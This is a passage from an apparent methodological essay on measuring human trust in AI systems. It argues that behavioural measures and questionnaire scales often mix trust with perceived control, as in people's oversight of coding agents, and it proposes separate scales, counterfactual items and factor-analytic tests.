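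Ullrich and colleagues call the decision to use a system a "proxy" for trust. They point out that people may ignore a warning light because they are used to it, without considering whether they still trust the car. They also suggest that participants who wanted to see the jungle may have persuaded themselves that the robot was reliable. In that case, skipping the checks would have raised the trust ratings, rather than the reverse.

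Participants gave up a day in the jungle each time they checked. The checks therefore measure how often people would give up something pleasant to protect an imaginary cat. That depends on their trust in the robot, but also on how much they enjoy pictures of the jungle.

### What else changes how much people monitor

In each case below, the packer's behavior changes while her opinion of the robot arm and her willingness to be vulnerable to it stay the same.

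| What changes | Example | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|
| workload | Her orders double before Christmas. | She looks at the arm less. |
| stakes | The boxes now contain medicines. | She opens more boxes to check them. |
| job rules | Her employer requires a check every ten minutes. | She checks every ten minutes. |
| cost of checking | A screen beside her shows what the arm is doing. | She checks more, because a glance is enough. |
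| skill | She learns to hear when a box is slipping. | She looks less but stops the arm sooner. |
| ability to intervene | Somebody disconnects her button. | She never stops the arm. |

Greenberg and Marble regard workload as an especially serious problem, writing in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* that "high workload necessitates neglect and acceptance, which saturates measurement". A measure is saturated when it has reached its limit and can no longer distinguish between people. If every packer is too busy to look up, packers who trust the arm will get the same score as those who fear it. Greenberg and Marble add that people use autonomous systems precisely when they have too much to do, so the measure is likely to fail where researchers most want to use it.

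They also object that a person who can choose whether to use a machine may still have no real alternative to using it, in which case her behaviour doesn't show whether she is willing to be vulnerable. The courier has to follow the AI's route, so he would seem very trusting if his employer measured his trust by how rarely he left it.

A simple calculation shows how several of these factors combine. Suppose the packer who weighs boxes loses money from his bonus for each wrong order. As before, *q* is the error rate he expects of the AI and *k* his chance of catching an error, here by weighing the box. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong order and *c* the cost of weighing one box, including his time. Weighing a box is worthwhile if

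q × k × L > c

Suppose k is 0.8, L is £2 and c is 4p. If he expects errors in 4 boxes out of 100, weighing a box saves him 6.4p on average, which is more than the 4p it costs, so he should weigh them. A colleague who expects errors in only 2 out of 100 would save 3.2p, which is less than the cost, so she shouldn't. In this case, they behave differently because they expect different error rates from the AI.

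But if the loss rises to £20, both should weigh every box. If the loss stays at £2 but they get so busy that weighing a box costs 10p of their time, neither should weigh any. In both cases they behave identically, although one still expects twice as many errors as the other. Real packers will probably respond to the same considerations without doing this arithmetic.

### Supervising a coding agent

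AI agents that write software make the problem worse because people can control them in several ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can also turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it is working.

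Experienced users approve the agent's actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. According to Blockchain News, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who have reached 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. New users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does in response to one message), and experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder plays down the difference in interruptions, which is only four percentage points, although the rate for experienced users is nearly double.

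Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. If we scored automatic approval as trust and interruptions as distrust, the two measures would contradict each other, and adding them together would hide the contradiction. As people gain experience, they probably stop reviewing each action in advance and step in when they need to, which is also the explanation in Anthropic's update on the study. A single scale from low to high trust can't represent this change in how they exercise control.

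A user who reviews every action has less need to interrupt, because she can refuse a bad action before it happens. Suppose that over 100 turns a new user refuses 10 actions and interrupts the agent 5 times, while an experienced user approves everything automatically and interrupts it 9 times. The experienced user interrupts more, but if we also count refusals, she intervenes less, 9 times rather than 15. If the new user had refused only 2 actions, the experienced user would have intervened more, 9 times rather than 7. We can't tell from the rate of interruptions alone whether experienced users intervene more or less overall.

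Longer turns could also produce more interruptions. If users interrupt the agent once for every 20 minutes it works, they will interrupt about 5% of one-minute turns and about 10% of two-minute turns. The Decoder suggests that experienced users set more ambitious tasks. If those tasks take longer, interruptions per turn could rise even if users interrupt no more often per minute.

Anthropic describes the gradual shift to automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", in the text that The Greek Courier reprinted. It adds that some of the shift may come from users changing the default settings to suit their preferences. Both explanations are plausible, but the share of users who approve automatically could also rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the agent, the share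 rises from 20% to 40%, because 20 of the remaining 50 users approve automatically. To rule this out, a researcher would have to follow the same users over time.

Manual approval is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A log would record such a user as checking every action when she was hardly checking anything. If she then turned on automatic approval just to avoid the clicking, the log would show a large increase in trust.

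The engineers also describe a *sandbox*, an isolated space where the agent's tools can't do anything dangerous. Somebody who turns on automatic approval inside a sandbox may be trusting the sandbox, just as the night engineer lets the AI run because he trusts the override. Approval logs would therefore be more informative if they also recorded what the agent could damage.

### When behaviour is good evidence

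There are still strong reasons to record behaviour. Whether the packer gets hurt depends partly on where she is looking, whatever rating she gives the arm. A safety manager who wants to know if anybody would notice a fault should count checks, even if he can't say why people make them, but he shouldn't report the count as a measure of trust.

Behaviour can also provide evidence of trust if the researcher keeps people's options and costs fixed. In the example of the weighed boxes, checks reflected the expected error rate as long as the loss, the cost of a check and the chance of finding an error stayed the same. An experimenter can arrange this more easily than a manager, by giving every participant the same workload, training and way to intervene, and changing only how reliable the AI is. If the same people check less after the AI improves, their higher opinion of it is a reasonable explanation.

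She could learn more by varying the cost of a check. Suppose the packer stops weighing boxes once a check costs 6.4p. If a wrong order costs him £2 and he thinks weighing reveals 80% of errors, he must expect errors in about 4 boxes out of 100 (6.4p ÷ 160p). This method assumes that he cares only about his bonus, and it estimates only his opinion of the AI's ability. But unlike a count of checks, it separates what he expects of the AI from what checking costs him.

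Using a worker's checking to measure his trust also requires that he be free to stop. If the warehouse requires him to weigh every box, he will do so whatever the price, so the researcher will have to ask him what he thinks of the AI.

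## Where control enters trust questionnaires

Asking the packer what he thinks of the AI helps only if his answers are about the AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite estimates that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires and that more than half of publications change the wording, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

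### What six scales ask about

Control is most prominent in the scale closest to the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. That scale, from *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999), has four items about employees and their company's top managers, including one about giving those managers complete control over one's future at the company. Researchers studying AI can replace "top management" with "the AI".

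Most scales that measure trust in machines are about the machine's qualities. Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) wrote the scale that AI researchers use most, which has 12 items such as "The system is reliable". Madsen and Gregor (2000) wrote 25 items for people who take advice from a computer, and Körber (2019) wrote 19 about automation. Malle and Ullman (2021) list 16 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "has integrity", and ask how well each describes a robot.

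The shortest scale here, from Adams and colleagues (2003), has two items. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a review of ways to evaluate AI systems that explain their decisions, presents it as the minimum a trust scale can contain. Respondents say whether they trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. The item about advice measures an intention to rely on the machine.

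The table sorts the items by whether they mention a person's control over the other party or imply it through wariness, care or a readiness to overrule.

| Scale | Mentions control | Implies control | Free of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and Davis (4 items) | giving managers complete control over one's future; giving them a critical task one could not monitor; wishing for a way to keep an eye on them | not wanting them to influence important issues | none |
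| Jian and colleagues (12) | none | being wary of the system; being suspicious of it | the other 10, such as "The system is reliable" |
| Madsen and Gregor (25) | none | believing the system rather than oneself when unsure | the other 24, such as "It is easy to follow what the system does" |
| Körber (19) | none | being careful with unfamiliar automated systems | the other 18, such as "I trust the system" |
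| Malle and Ullman (16) | none | none | all 16 |
| Adams and colleagues (2) | none | none | both |

Five of the six scales have no item that mentions control, so trust questionnaires in general are not full of questions about it. A few items are hard to place. Körber has one about whether the system can take over complicated tasks, but the machine is what takes over, so the item is about ability. Jian and colleagues have one about whether the system "provides security". This item describes the system, but the night engineer at the water plant might agree with it because of his alarm.

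Researchers also rarely include control among the parts of trust. Of the twelve scales that Everett and colleagues tabulate, eight have subscales, and only one of those has a subscale for the user's control. That scale has sixteen items, and Larasati (2025) developed it in *Human and AI Trust* for people without medical training who use medical AI. Five of its eight subscales have the same names as Madsen and Gregor's. The other three include user autonomy, which contains the item about feeling in control.

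Another of the twelve, by Wischnewski, Doebler and Krämer, has a vigilance subscale with items such as "I am careful when using" the system. People can be careful without being distrustful. The day engineer, for example, came to trust the AI by checking its doses. Researchers who report vigilance separately can see whether it goes with low or high trust, but they lose that information if they reverse the vigilance score and add it to the rest.

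### Items that mention control

A person's control can change her answers in four ways:

1. The item mentions her control.
2. The researcher counts her wish to monitor the AI as distrust.
3. The item doesn't make clear whether it is about the AI alone or the AI together with the people and equipment that supervise it.
4. The item is only about the AI, but she answers it on the assumption that she can step in.

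Larasati's item "I feel in control" mentions control directly. If the packer working with the robot arm gets a joystick, she should agree with the item more strongly even if she thinks no better of the AI. Her answer can also reflect how the AI behaves, because people don't feel in control of a machine that ignores their instructions. A researcher who wants to measure that behavior could reword the item as "The AI does what I tell it to do". The joystick might still affect the packer's answer by giving her more chances to see whether the AI follows instructions, but then she would be reporting something she had learned about the AI.

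Larasati's scale also covers control by other people. One item is about feeling assured because a reputable institution made the AI and it has therefore gone through credible regulation. A patient could agree with this without having any opinion of the AI itself. Another item is about believing the AI rather than oneself when unsure of its result. A higher overall score can therefore come from being in control, from having regulators who are in control, or from letting the AI's judgement prevail over one's own.

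### The wish to monitor

Questionnaires often include statements that a trusting person should disagree with. Before averaging the answers, researchers reverse the scores on these items, so a 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes a 6. Mayer and Davis do this with their item about wishing for a good way to keep an eye on top management.

For the packer, the item might become "I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on the arm". She may agree because she distrusts the AI, or because the boxes contain medicines and she is responsible for them. If the warehouse then puts a screen on her bench that shows what the arm is doing, she has a good way to keep an eye on it and no longer needs to wish for one. She might now mark 2 instead of 6, and after reversing the scores the researcher would record a large increase in trust, even though neither the AI nor her opinion of it has changed.

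A better version would be "If nobody watched the arm, the AI would do something dangerous with it". The researcher would still reverse the score, but the packer's answer would depend on how she expects the AI to behave, and the screen would affect her answer only if she learned something from it. However, the new item measures perceived trustworthiness and not her willingness to be vulnerable, so the researcher would need another item to measure that willingness.

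Wariness raises a similar difficulty. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes a study that used Jian and colleagues' scale because it suits automatic systems in general, and treated all 12 items together as representing the user's trust. The level of automation determines how much of a task is left to the person. Someone with more chances to step in may be less wary of a system for that reason, which would raise her total. We can't tell from the total alone whether people thought better of the automation or felt less need to be on guard, though this doesn't show that the study's results are wrong.

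### The unstated override

When people are asked whether they would follow the machine's advice, their answers may depend on what they could do afterwards, even though this item seems among the least likely in the table to involve control.

Suppose a questionnaire asks a doctor whether she would follow an AI's treatment advice. She says she would if the AI recommends a tablet, because she can stop it if the patient feels worse, but not if it recommends removing a kidney. She may think the AI is equally accurate about both. The researcher could instead ask, "Would you follow the machine's advice if you could not change the decision afterwards?"

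This version has a drawback too, since a doctor may say no because of the greater risk to the patient. The researcher could instead ask whether the doctor would follow the advice if she could change the decision the next day. The researcher would learn less about her trust in the AI, but every doctor would be answering the same question. With the original item, each doctor decides for herself whether the decision is about a tablet or a kidney.

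### Trust in what?

When the night engineer answers Jian and colleagues' item "I can trust the system", he can count his alarm and his override as part of the system. Replacing "system" with "AI", as Scharowski and colleagues did throughout the scale, should help, but it may not be enough, because people don't always know which parts of a system are the AI. A passenger in a self-driving taxi who says she trusts the AI may not realise that staff in a control room sometimes help it through roadworks.

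For the water plant, a researcher could write the item "I can trust the dose that the AI chooses, before the alarm or an engineer has checked it". The night engineer would then have to leave his safeguards out of his answer.

Even when an item is clearly about the AI, people may be judging from the combined results of the AI and the checks on its work. Suppose the packer who weighs boxes catches 8 of every 10 errors. A manager who sees only customers' complaints will notice very few wrong orders and may sincerely agree that the AI is reliable. Rewording the item wouldn't fix this, because he has never seen the AI's work without the packer's corrections.

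Some scales contain items about something their names don't suggest. *Metrics for Explainable AI* describes a 2010 scale by Montague that was meant to measure trust in medical diagnostic instruments, but all its items were about the health care provider. Patients who liked their doctor would therefore have appeared to trust the instruments. Körber's questionnaire includes items about the developers, but he puts them in a separate subscale, so researchers can leave them out.

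*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports related problems from a full reading of 86 papers on human-AI teaming. It says that "trust" may refer to trust in the AI, human teammates, the mixed team or the organisation that uses the AI, and that researchers should state which they mean. The night engineer's score of 6 is closest to trust in the mixed team, though it also reflects an alarm.

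Shi and colleagues did not count how many papers leave this unstated. Their nearest figure is that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Another 45 made clear that the AI was visible but not to whom. Who sees the output matters for trust ratings because a nurse who knows that a senior doctor sees the same recommendation may be counting on the doctor to object. Shi and colleagues point out that papers could name the audience in a single clause.

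The audit also suggests that it can be hard to establish who was in control. Trained coders classified the authority in each paper by looking for who could act on the AI's output, contest it or override it. Before they settled their differences, one pair of coders agreed on 5 of the 15 papers they could compare, and another pair on 6 of 10. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the categories were hard to tell apart, rather than because the papers were unclear. The numbers are also small, and Shi and colleagues chose the 86 papers to show a variety of arrangements, so we can't infer from their figures how common these problems are in the field.

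### A scale that turned out to measure two things

A mixed score can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with Jian and colleagues' scale. Seven of its items are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". In the original research, trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, so Jian and colleagues concluded that they were two ends of one scale. Many researchers have since reversed the scores on the five unfavourable items and reported a single trust score.

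Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this is justified for AI. After removing incomplete and unsuitable responses, they had answers from 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One machine worked properly and the other failed. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video, which produced 2,970 sets of answers.

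The researchers then used a form of factor analysis that compares the pattern of answers with a structure specified in advance. They compared one factor for all 12 items with separate factors for trust and distrust. Three common measures of fit gave these results:

| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Desired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
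| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or less |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or more |

The one-factor model misses all three fit targets. The two-factor model meets two of them but clearly misses the RMSEA target, so it fits the answers better, though not perfectly.

Trust and distrust were strongly correlated (−0.70), but each score accounted for only about half of the variation in the other (0.70² = 0.49). Trust had a correlation of 0.41 with positive feelings such as enthusiasm. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, its correlation with those feelings should have been about −0.41, but it was −0.17.

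A single score can hide the difference between low distrust and high trust. After watching the chatbot that worked, people gave it 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all 12 gives 5.04, which looks like fairly high trust. The separate scores suggest that people saw little to be suspicious of but were only moderately trusting. That seems sensible, because the chatbot had correctly answered an easy question about whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The comparison is rough, because people may need more evidence to agree that a chatbot has integrity than to disagree that it is deceptive.

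### The case for separating trust from distrust

Scharowski and colleagues argue that the trust and distrust scores should stay separate, and not only for statistical reasons. A low score on a single scale could come from somebody who has seen the AI fail or from somebody who knows nothing about it. With two scores, the first person would be low on trust and high on distrust, and the second would be low on both.

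A person can also be high on both trust and distrust. In their example, somebody lets a chatbot write poems but always checks its scientific references. She has good reason to trust it with the first task and distrust it with the second. A single score would put her in the middle, alongside people who have no strong opinion.

They also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust and distrust are different ways of coping with uncertainty. Trust lets people take a risk by disregarding possible bad outcomes, while distrust leads them to protect themselves. If he is right, distrust is the part of the scale most likely to be related to control, because monitoring an AI and keeping an override are ways of protecting oneself.

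The main objection is that the two factors may come from the wording. In Jian and colleagues' scale, every trust item is favourable and every distrust item is unfavourable, so we can't tell whether people are responding to the topic or the tone. Scharowski and Perrig (2023) explain in *Distrust in (X)AI* how tone could produce a second factor. Some people answer carelessly and overlook that an item is unfavourable. According to one study Scharowski and Perrig discuss, it can be enough for 10% of respondents to do this to distort the results. Others have no strong opinion and mildly agree with both kinds of item.

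Scharowski and colleagues guarded against carelessness in the larger study by including two items that told participants which answer to give. These items make careless answers a less likely explanation, but they don't address the possibility that careful participants had no strong opinion.

Researchers found a similar split into two factors in the System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. Two experts on the questionnaire recommended still treating it as one scale because the factors only reflected whether items were worded positively or negatively. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis take a similar view of trust. They argue that measuring distrust separately adds little if it is just the opposite of trust, and that researchers who claim to study distrust have mostly reversed the items of trust scales. Scharowski and Perrig reply that there are theoretical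 reasons to separate trust from distrust, but none to separate good usability from bad.

A researcher could test the objection by adding items such as "I am not suspicious of the AI", which is about distrust but favourable in tone. If answers to it correlate more strongly with the other distrust items, after reverse-scoring, than with "The AI is reliable", the topic of an item matters more than its tone. If they correlate more strongly with "The AI is reliable", tone matters more.

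### What this implies for control

The study did not test control. Participants watched recordings and couldn't intervene, and none of the 12 items mentions a person's control, so the study has limited relevance here. But the scale, though popular and carefully made, probably measures two quantities, and researchers have been able to report them as one number for more than twenty years. A single total from a trust scale with items about control deserves the same suspicion.

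Control may be harder to separate from trust than distrust is. Trust and distrust items differ in tone, which may have helped factor analysis to separate them. Larasati's item about feeling in control is favourable, like most trust items. If people who like a system tend to agree with every favourable statement about it, they will answer the control and trust items similarly, and factor analysis may group these items together even if they measure different constructs.

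A follow-up could give half of the participants in a driving simulator a brake pedal and compare the two groups' trust and distrust scores. If those with a brake were less distrustful but no more trusting, their combined score would still be higher, and a researcher who reported only that score would conclude that the brake had increased their trust in the car.

### Reasons to keep some items about control

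The simplest way to avoid this problem would be to use only items that don't involve control. Malle and Ullman's scale would be suitable, as would nearly all the items in Madsen and Gregor's. But these items avoid control largely because they are about the AI's qualities. They would measure whether the packer thinks the AI is skilled and consistent, but not whether she would put her hand in the box while the AI moves the arm. Scharowski and colleagues similarly criticize questionnaires that measure trustworthiness but are presented as measures of trust.

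The best argument for Mayer and Davis's items is that if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, being ready to hand over control may be the most direct sign of it. A packer who would let the AI run the arm with no way of stopping it accepts that she might get hurt, and it is hard to see why she would do so freely if she didn't trust the AI.

The argument supports items about giving up control but not items about having it. A joystick gives the packer more control, so she should agree more strongly that she feels in control, but it gives her no immediate reason to be more willing to let the AI run the arm without her. Larasati's scale counts having control as trust, while Mayer and Davis's counts being willing to give it up. Combining items from both would add together two things that needn't change together and may even move in opposite directions, since people who value being in control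 may be the least willing to give it up.

Items about handing over control also have weaknesses. "Complete control" is so extreme that almost every packer might mark 1, including those who trust the AI a good deal. The day engineer might refuse to hand it over because she is accountable for the water. The courier has no control over his route, so he can't sensibly say whether he would give it up.

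Asking about smaller steps would deal with the first of these problems. The researcher could tell the packers to imagine that their stop buttons don't work, and then ask separately whether they would let the AI move the arm while they are in another room, at the next bench, or reaching into the same box. Packers who would refuse to give the AI complete control could still differ in how much they would allow. The researcher could also ask those who refuse why they did, to separate reasons that concern the AI, such as "the arm jerks," from reasons that don't, such as "my supervisor would fire me."

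## How the confusion distorts scores and how to prevent it

A questionnaire that averages items about control with items about trust can show a change in trust when nobody's trust has changed. The error is easy to calculate and can raise or lower the score.

### A gain in trust that never happened

Suppose a ten-item questionnaire about the robot arm has seven items about trust in the AI and three about control, such as "I feel in control when I work with the arm". A researcher gives it to two groups of packers, one with stop buttons and one without. Both groups trust the AI equally, averaging 4 out of 7 on the trust items. On the control items, the group with buttons averages 6 and the group without averages 3.

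| | With a button | Without a button | Apparent effect of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trust items | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Three control items | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Average of all ten | 4.6 | 3.7 | +0.9 |
| Average of all ten, control items reversed | 3.4 | 4.3 | −0.9 |

The first average is (7 × 4 + 3 × 6) ÷ 10, or 4.6, and the second is (7 × 4 + 3 × 3) ÷ 10, or 3.7. The button seems to have raised trust by 0.9 points.

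Another researcher might regard control as a sign of distrust and reverse the scores on the three control items, so that a 6 becomes a 2 and a 3 becomes a 5. She would then conclude from the same answers that the button had lowered trust by 0.9 points. If both researchers published, readers might think the evidence on stop buttons was mixed.

The error equals the proportion of items about control times the difference in people's answers to those items, here 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Even one control item in ten would produce a false gain of 0.3.

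Internal consistency doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a scale has seven trust items and three control items. Items of the same type correlate at 0.6, and each trust item correlates with each control item at 0.3. The average correlation across all pairs is then 0.46, and Cronbach's alpha is about 0.89. Researchers also often check whether alpha improves when they drop an item. Here, dropping any one of the control items leaves it at 0.89, and dropping all three raises it only to 0.91.

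A researcher who relies on alpha is more likely to notice the false loss, which makes control look bad for trust, than the error that makes control look good for it. Reversing the control items turns the correlations of 0.3 into −0.3, which lowers alpha to 0.69, just below the conventional minimum of 0.7.

### What a false score leads to

A larger sample makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. With 50 packers in each group and scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.9 points less than once in 10,000 studies. The groups do differ, but in perceived control rather than trust.

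The error can also hide a real loss of trust. If the packers with buttons have an older arm that drops boxes, they may average only 3 on the trust items. Their ten-item score would be 3.9, still higher than the 3.7 of the packers who trust the AI more.

Scores that mix trust and control items can exaggerate how closely trust is related to reliance. Suppose the average of the seven trust items correlates at 0.2 with how often packers leave the arm alone, and the average of the three control items correlates at 0.5, because people who can stop the arm are more willing to let it run. With the item correlations above, the ten-item score would correlate with reliance at 0.34. Trust would then seem to account for 11% of the variation in reliance, although the trust items account for only 4%.

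Confusing trust with control is especially likely to distort comparisons between levels of autonomy, because more autonomy for the AI usually means less control for the person. In the next table, the manufacturer allows more autonomy only in more accurate versions of the AI, so packers trust those versions more.

| What the AI does | Trust items | Control items | Ten-item score |
|---|---|---|---|
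| proposes each movement and waits for approval | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| moves the arm unless the packer objects | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| moves the arm whether or not she objects | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Trust rises by a full point from the first version to the last, but the ten-item score falls by half a point. A researcher relying on that score would wrongly report that people trust autonomous systems less.

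Designers who follow such results may spend money on the wrong changes. After seeing a false gain of 0.9, a manufacturer might add buttons to an unreliable arm instead of repairing its grip, and assume it had dealt with the packers' distrust. After seeing the false loss, it might remove the buttons to increase trust. The packers would lose their protection and trust the AI no more than before.

Researchers can correct a trust score that includes control items only if they know how people answered those items. Suppose three of a scale's ten items measure control, and a study reports an average score of 4.6. A researcher who has the individual answers can drop the three control items and recalculate the average. If she has only the overall score and the control average, say 6, she can still work out that the trust items averaged (4.6 − 0.3 × 6) ÷ 0.7 = 4. If she has only the overall score,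 she can't tell how much people trusted the AI, so studies should report the trust and control averages separately.

### Writing the questions

To prevent the error, the researcher should first tell people what they are rating. The questionnaire could begin with a note such as: "In these questions, 'the AI' means the program that moves the arm. Please leave out the stop button, your supervisor and anything you do yourself." People may forget the note by the sixth item, so the researcher should repeat it in the items that matter most.

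The next step is to write a separate scale for perceived control, with items such as "I can stop the arm before it hits me" and "I decide which box the arm packs next". These two items may need separate scores, since a stop button affects the first but not the second. The researcher should never add either one to the trust score.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, already follows this practice. In *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems*, Pu, Chen and Hu (2011) set out to measure fifteen constructs with 43 questions, which they later reduced to 32. One construct, user control, covers whether people feel in control, for instance because they can revise their preferences or ask for new suggestions. According to RecSysWiki's *Standardization of user-centric evaluation*, the framework classes control as a belief about the system and trust as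 an attitude to it.

Chiou and colleagues partly did the same in their rescue robot experiment. They asked two questions about trust in the robot, two about participants' self-confidence and two about how well the person and the robot understood each other. But they didn't ask how much control participants felt they had, although the two groups differed in whether the robot's AI could also switch modes. A few questions about control would have shown whether participants noticed this difference.

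Separate scales make questionnaires longer. Chiou and colleagues asked their six questions after each of five runs, so every participant gave 30 answers. Adding three items about control and three about working without an override would have doubled that to 60, and tired people answer carelessly. The researchers could have asked the extra questions only after the last run, but then they wouldn't have seen how those answers changed between runs. Pu and colleagues offer a fifteen-question version of their questionnaire. Short versions save time, but a researcher can't calculate alpha or run a factor analysis on a construct that has only one item.

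The third step is to ask the counterfactual question, such as "If the stop button were out of order today, would you let the AI move the arm while you reach into the same box?" Both groups then answer about working without a button, but packers who have one must imagine this, while the others do it every day. The researcher can make the comparison fairer by also asking packers without a button what they would do if they had one, so that each group answers one question about its real situation and one about an imagined one.

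To check the imagined answers, the researcher could switch off the buttons after asking the question, do one run with empty boxes and a slow arm, and see who still reaches in. If the answers predict what people do, she has some reason to believe them about faster arms, though people may behave differently when the danger is greater.

Before the main study, she should also interview about a dozen packers, some with buttons and some without. She can ask them why they gave each answer, what they took "the AI" to mean, and what would have made them choose a lower number. In such an interview, the night engineer at the water plant would reveal his misreading by saying he was thinking of his alarm. Interviews with so few people can't show how common a misreading is, but if even one or two people misread an item, that is a good reason to rewrite it.

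Interviews may also show that people don't make a distinction that researchers find obvious. Pu and colleagues considered separating new suggestions from those that are both new and surprising, but decided against it because the distinction would confuse people. If packers can't tell "I trust the arm" from "I feel safe near the arm", the researcher will have to ask about something more concrete, such as how many boxes in 100 they expect the AI to drop.

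### Testing whether the scales are separate

After collecting the answers, the researcher can compare a model with one factor behind all the items to a model with separate factors for trust and control. The one-factor model is the same as the two-factor model with the correlation between the factors fixed at 1. If fixing the correlation makes the model fit the answers much worse, the items don't all measure the same thing.

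Scharowski and colleagues used this comparison to separate trust from distrust, and both resulting scales had a high alpha (0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust). In *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2025) compared two trust questionnaires and concluded that even scales meant to measure trust may measure different things. Their multilevel method is useful when the same people give several ratings, because it separates differences between people from changes within one person. For example, packers who feel more in control may trust the AI more than their colleagues do, even if no packer's trust rises on days when she feels more in control.

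A second test is the *heterotrait-monotrait ratio*, or HTMT. It compares how strongly items from different scales correlate with how strongly items from the same scale do:

HTMT = average correlation between the scales ÷ √(average correlation within scale 1 × average correlation within scale 2)

In the ten-item example, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.5. A ratio close to 1 would mean that trust items were about as closely related to control items as to each other. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.85 or, less strictly, 0.90. The ratio of 0.5 therefore shows that the scale contains two separate sets of items, which the alpha of 0.89 did not show.

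Researchers can run this test whenever they introduce a new scale. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) did so with a new questionnaire about how well an AI's values seem to match the user's. Among 225 people, the new questionnaire's ratios with several parts of an established trust questionnaire ranged from 0.236 to 0.707. Researchers could test a perceived control scale the same way.

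The result isn't always so clear. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, compared trust with anthropomorphism, the tendency to see a machine as human. It reports a ratio of 0.871, which passes the looser limit but fails the stricter one. Fixing the correlation between the two factors at 1 made the model fit significantly worse, and the study concludes that they are distinct but closely related. That is reasonable, but the second test is easy to pass. In a large enough sample, this constraint would significantly worsen the fit even if the factors correlated at 0.95, although a researcher would then gain little by measuring both.

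She also needs to know whether the trust scale works the same way with and without an override, a property called *measurement invariance*. Two packers who trust the AI equally should on average give the same answer to each item, whichever group they are in. A single trust scale made of all ten items in the example would fail this test, because the two groups give the same answers to the seven trust items but differ by 3 points on the other three. No single difference in trust could explain all their answers.

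The test cannot detect a distortion that shifts the scores on all items equally. If having a button makes packers feel at ease and adds half a point to every trust item, no item stands out, and the statistics look the same as they would after a real increase in trust. Researchers need the wording of the items, the interviews or an experiment to distinguish the two cases.

Perceived risk also deserves a separate score, because a stop button can lower it directly. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a trust scale with four factors: competence, benevolence and integrity combined, feelings, and perceived risk. All the ratios between the factors were below 0.70, which supports scoring them separately. A researcher who added them into one total could repeat the mistake made with the control items, since packers who feel safer because of a button would appear to trust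 the AI more.

No study of people working with an AI teammate seems to have tested trust and perceived control as separate factors and then checked whether both scales work the same way with and without an override. The closest is by Pu and colleagues, who checked their constructs with a large user survey and report that the results support their framework. But rejecting a film suggestion is very different from stopping a robot arm, and such a survey doesn't show how trust changes when someone gains or loses control.

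### Varying the AI and the override separately

An experiment can show whether a trust scale responds to the AI's accuracy, people's ability to override it, or both. The simplest design crosses two versions of the AI with two levels of control. In a simulated warehouse, the AI could choose the right item for either 95 or 75 out of 100 boxes, and participants could work with or without a button to reject its choice. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of the four groups.

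If the scales work properly, the average scores should look roughly like this:

| | Trust items | Control items | Mixed ten-item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI, override | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Reliable AI, no override | 5 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Unreliable AI, override | 3 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Unreliable AI, no override | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Scores on the trust items change only with the AI's reliability, and scores on the control items change only with the override. The mixed score changes with both, by 1.4 points for reliability and 0.9 for the override, so readers can't tell from it which one people were rating.

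Real answers will be less tidy. Success makes people feel more in control, so scores on the control items may fall from 6 to 5 when the AI is unreliable. That would not invalidate the trust scale. A rise in scores on the trust items when participants have an override would be more serious. It could mean that the items are partly measuring perceived control, or that the override has given people a reason to trust the AI more.

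The researcher can reduce this ambiguity by showing all participants the AI's original choice for every box and telling them whether it was right, before anyone can change it. Otherwise, participants with an override might see fewer wrong boxes leave the warehouse and give the AI credit for their own corrections. If the override still raised trust scores, the increase would not be because those participants had learned more about the AI's accuracy. She could then ask the counterfactual question to find out whether the increase would remain without the button.

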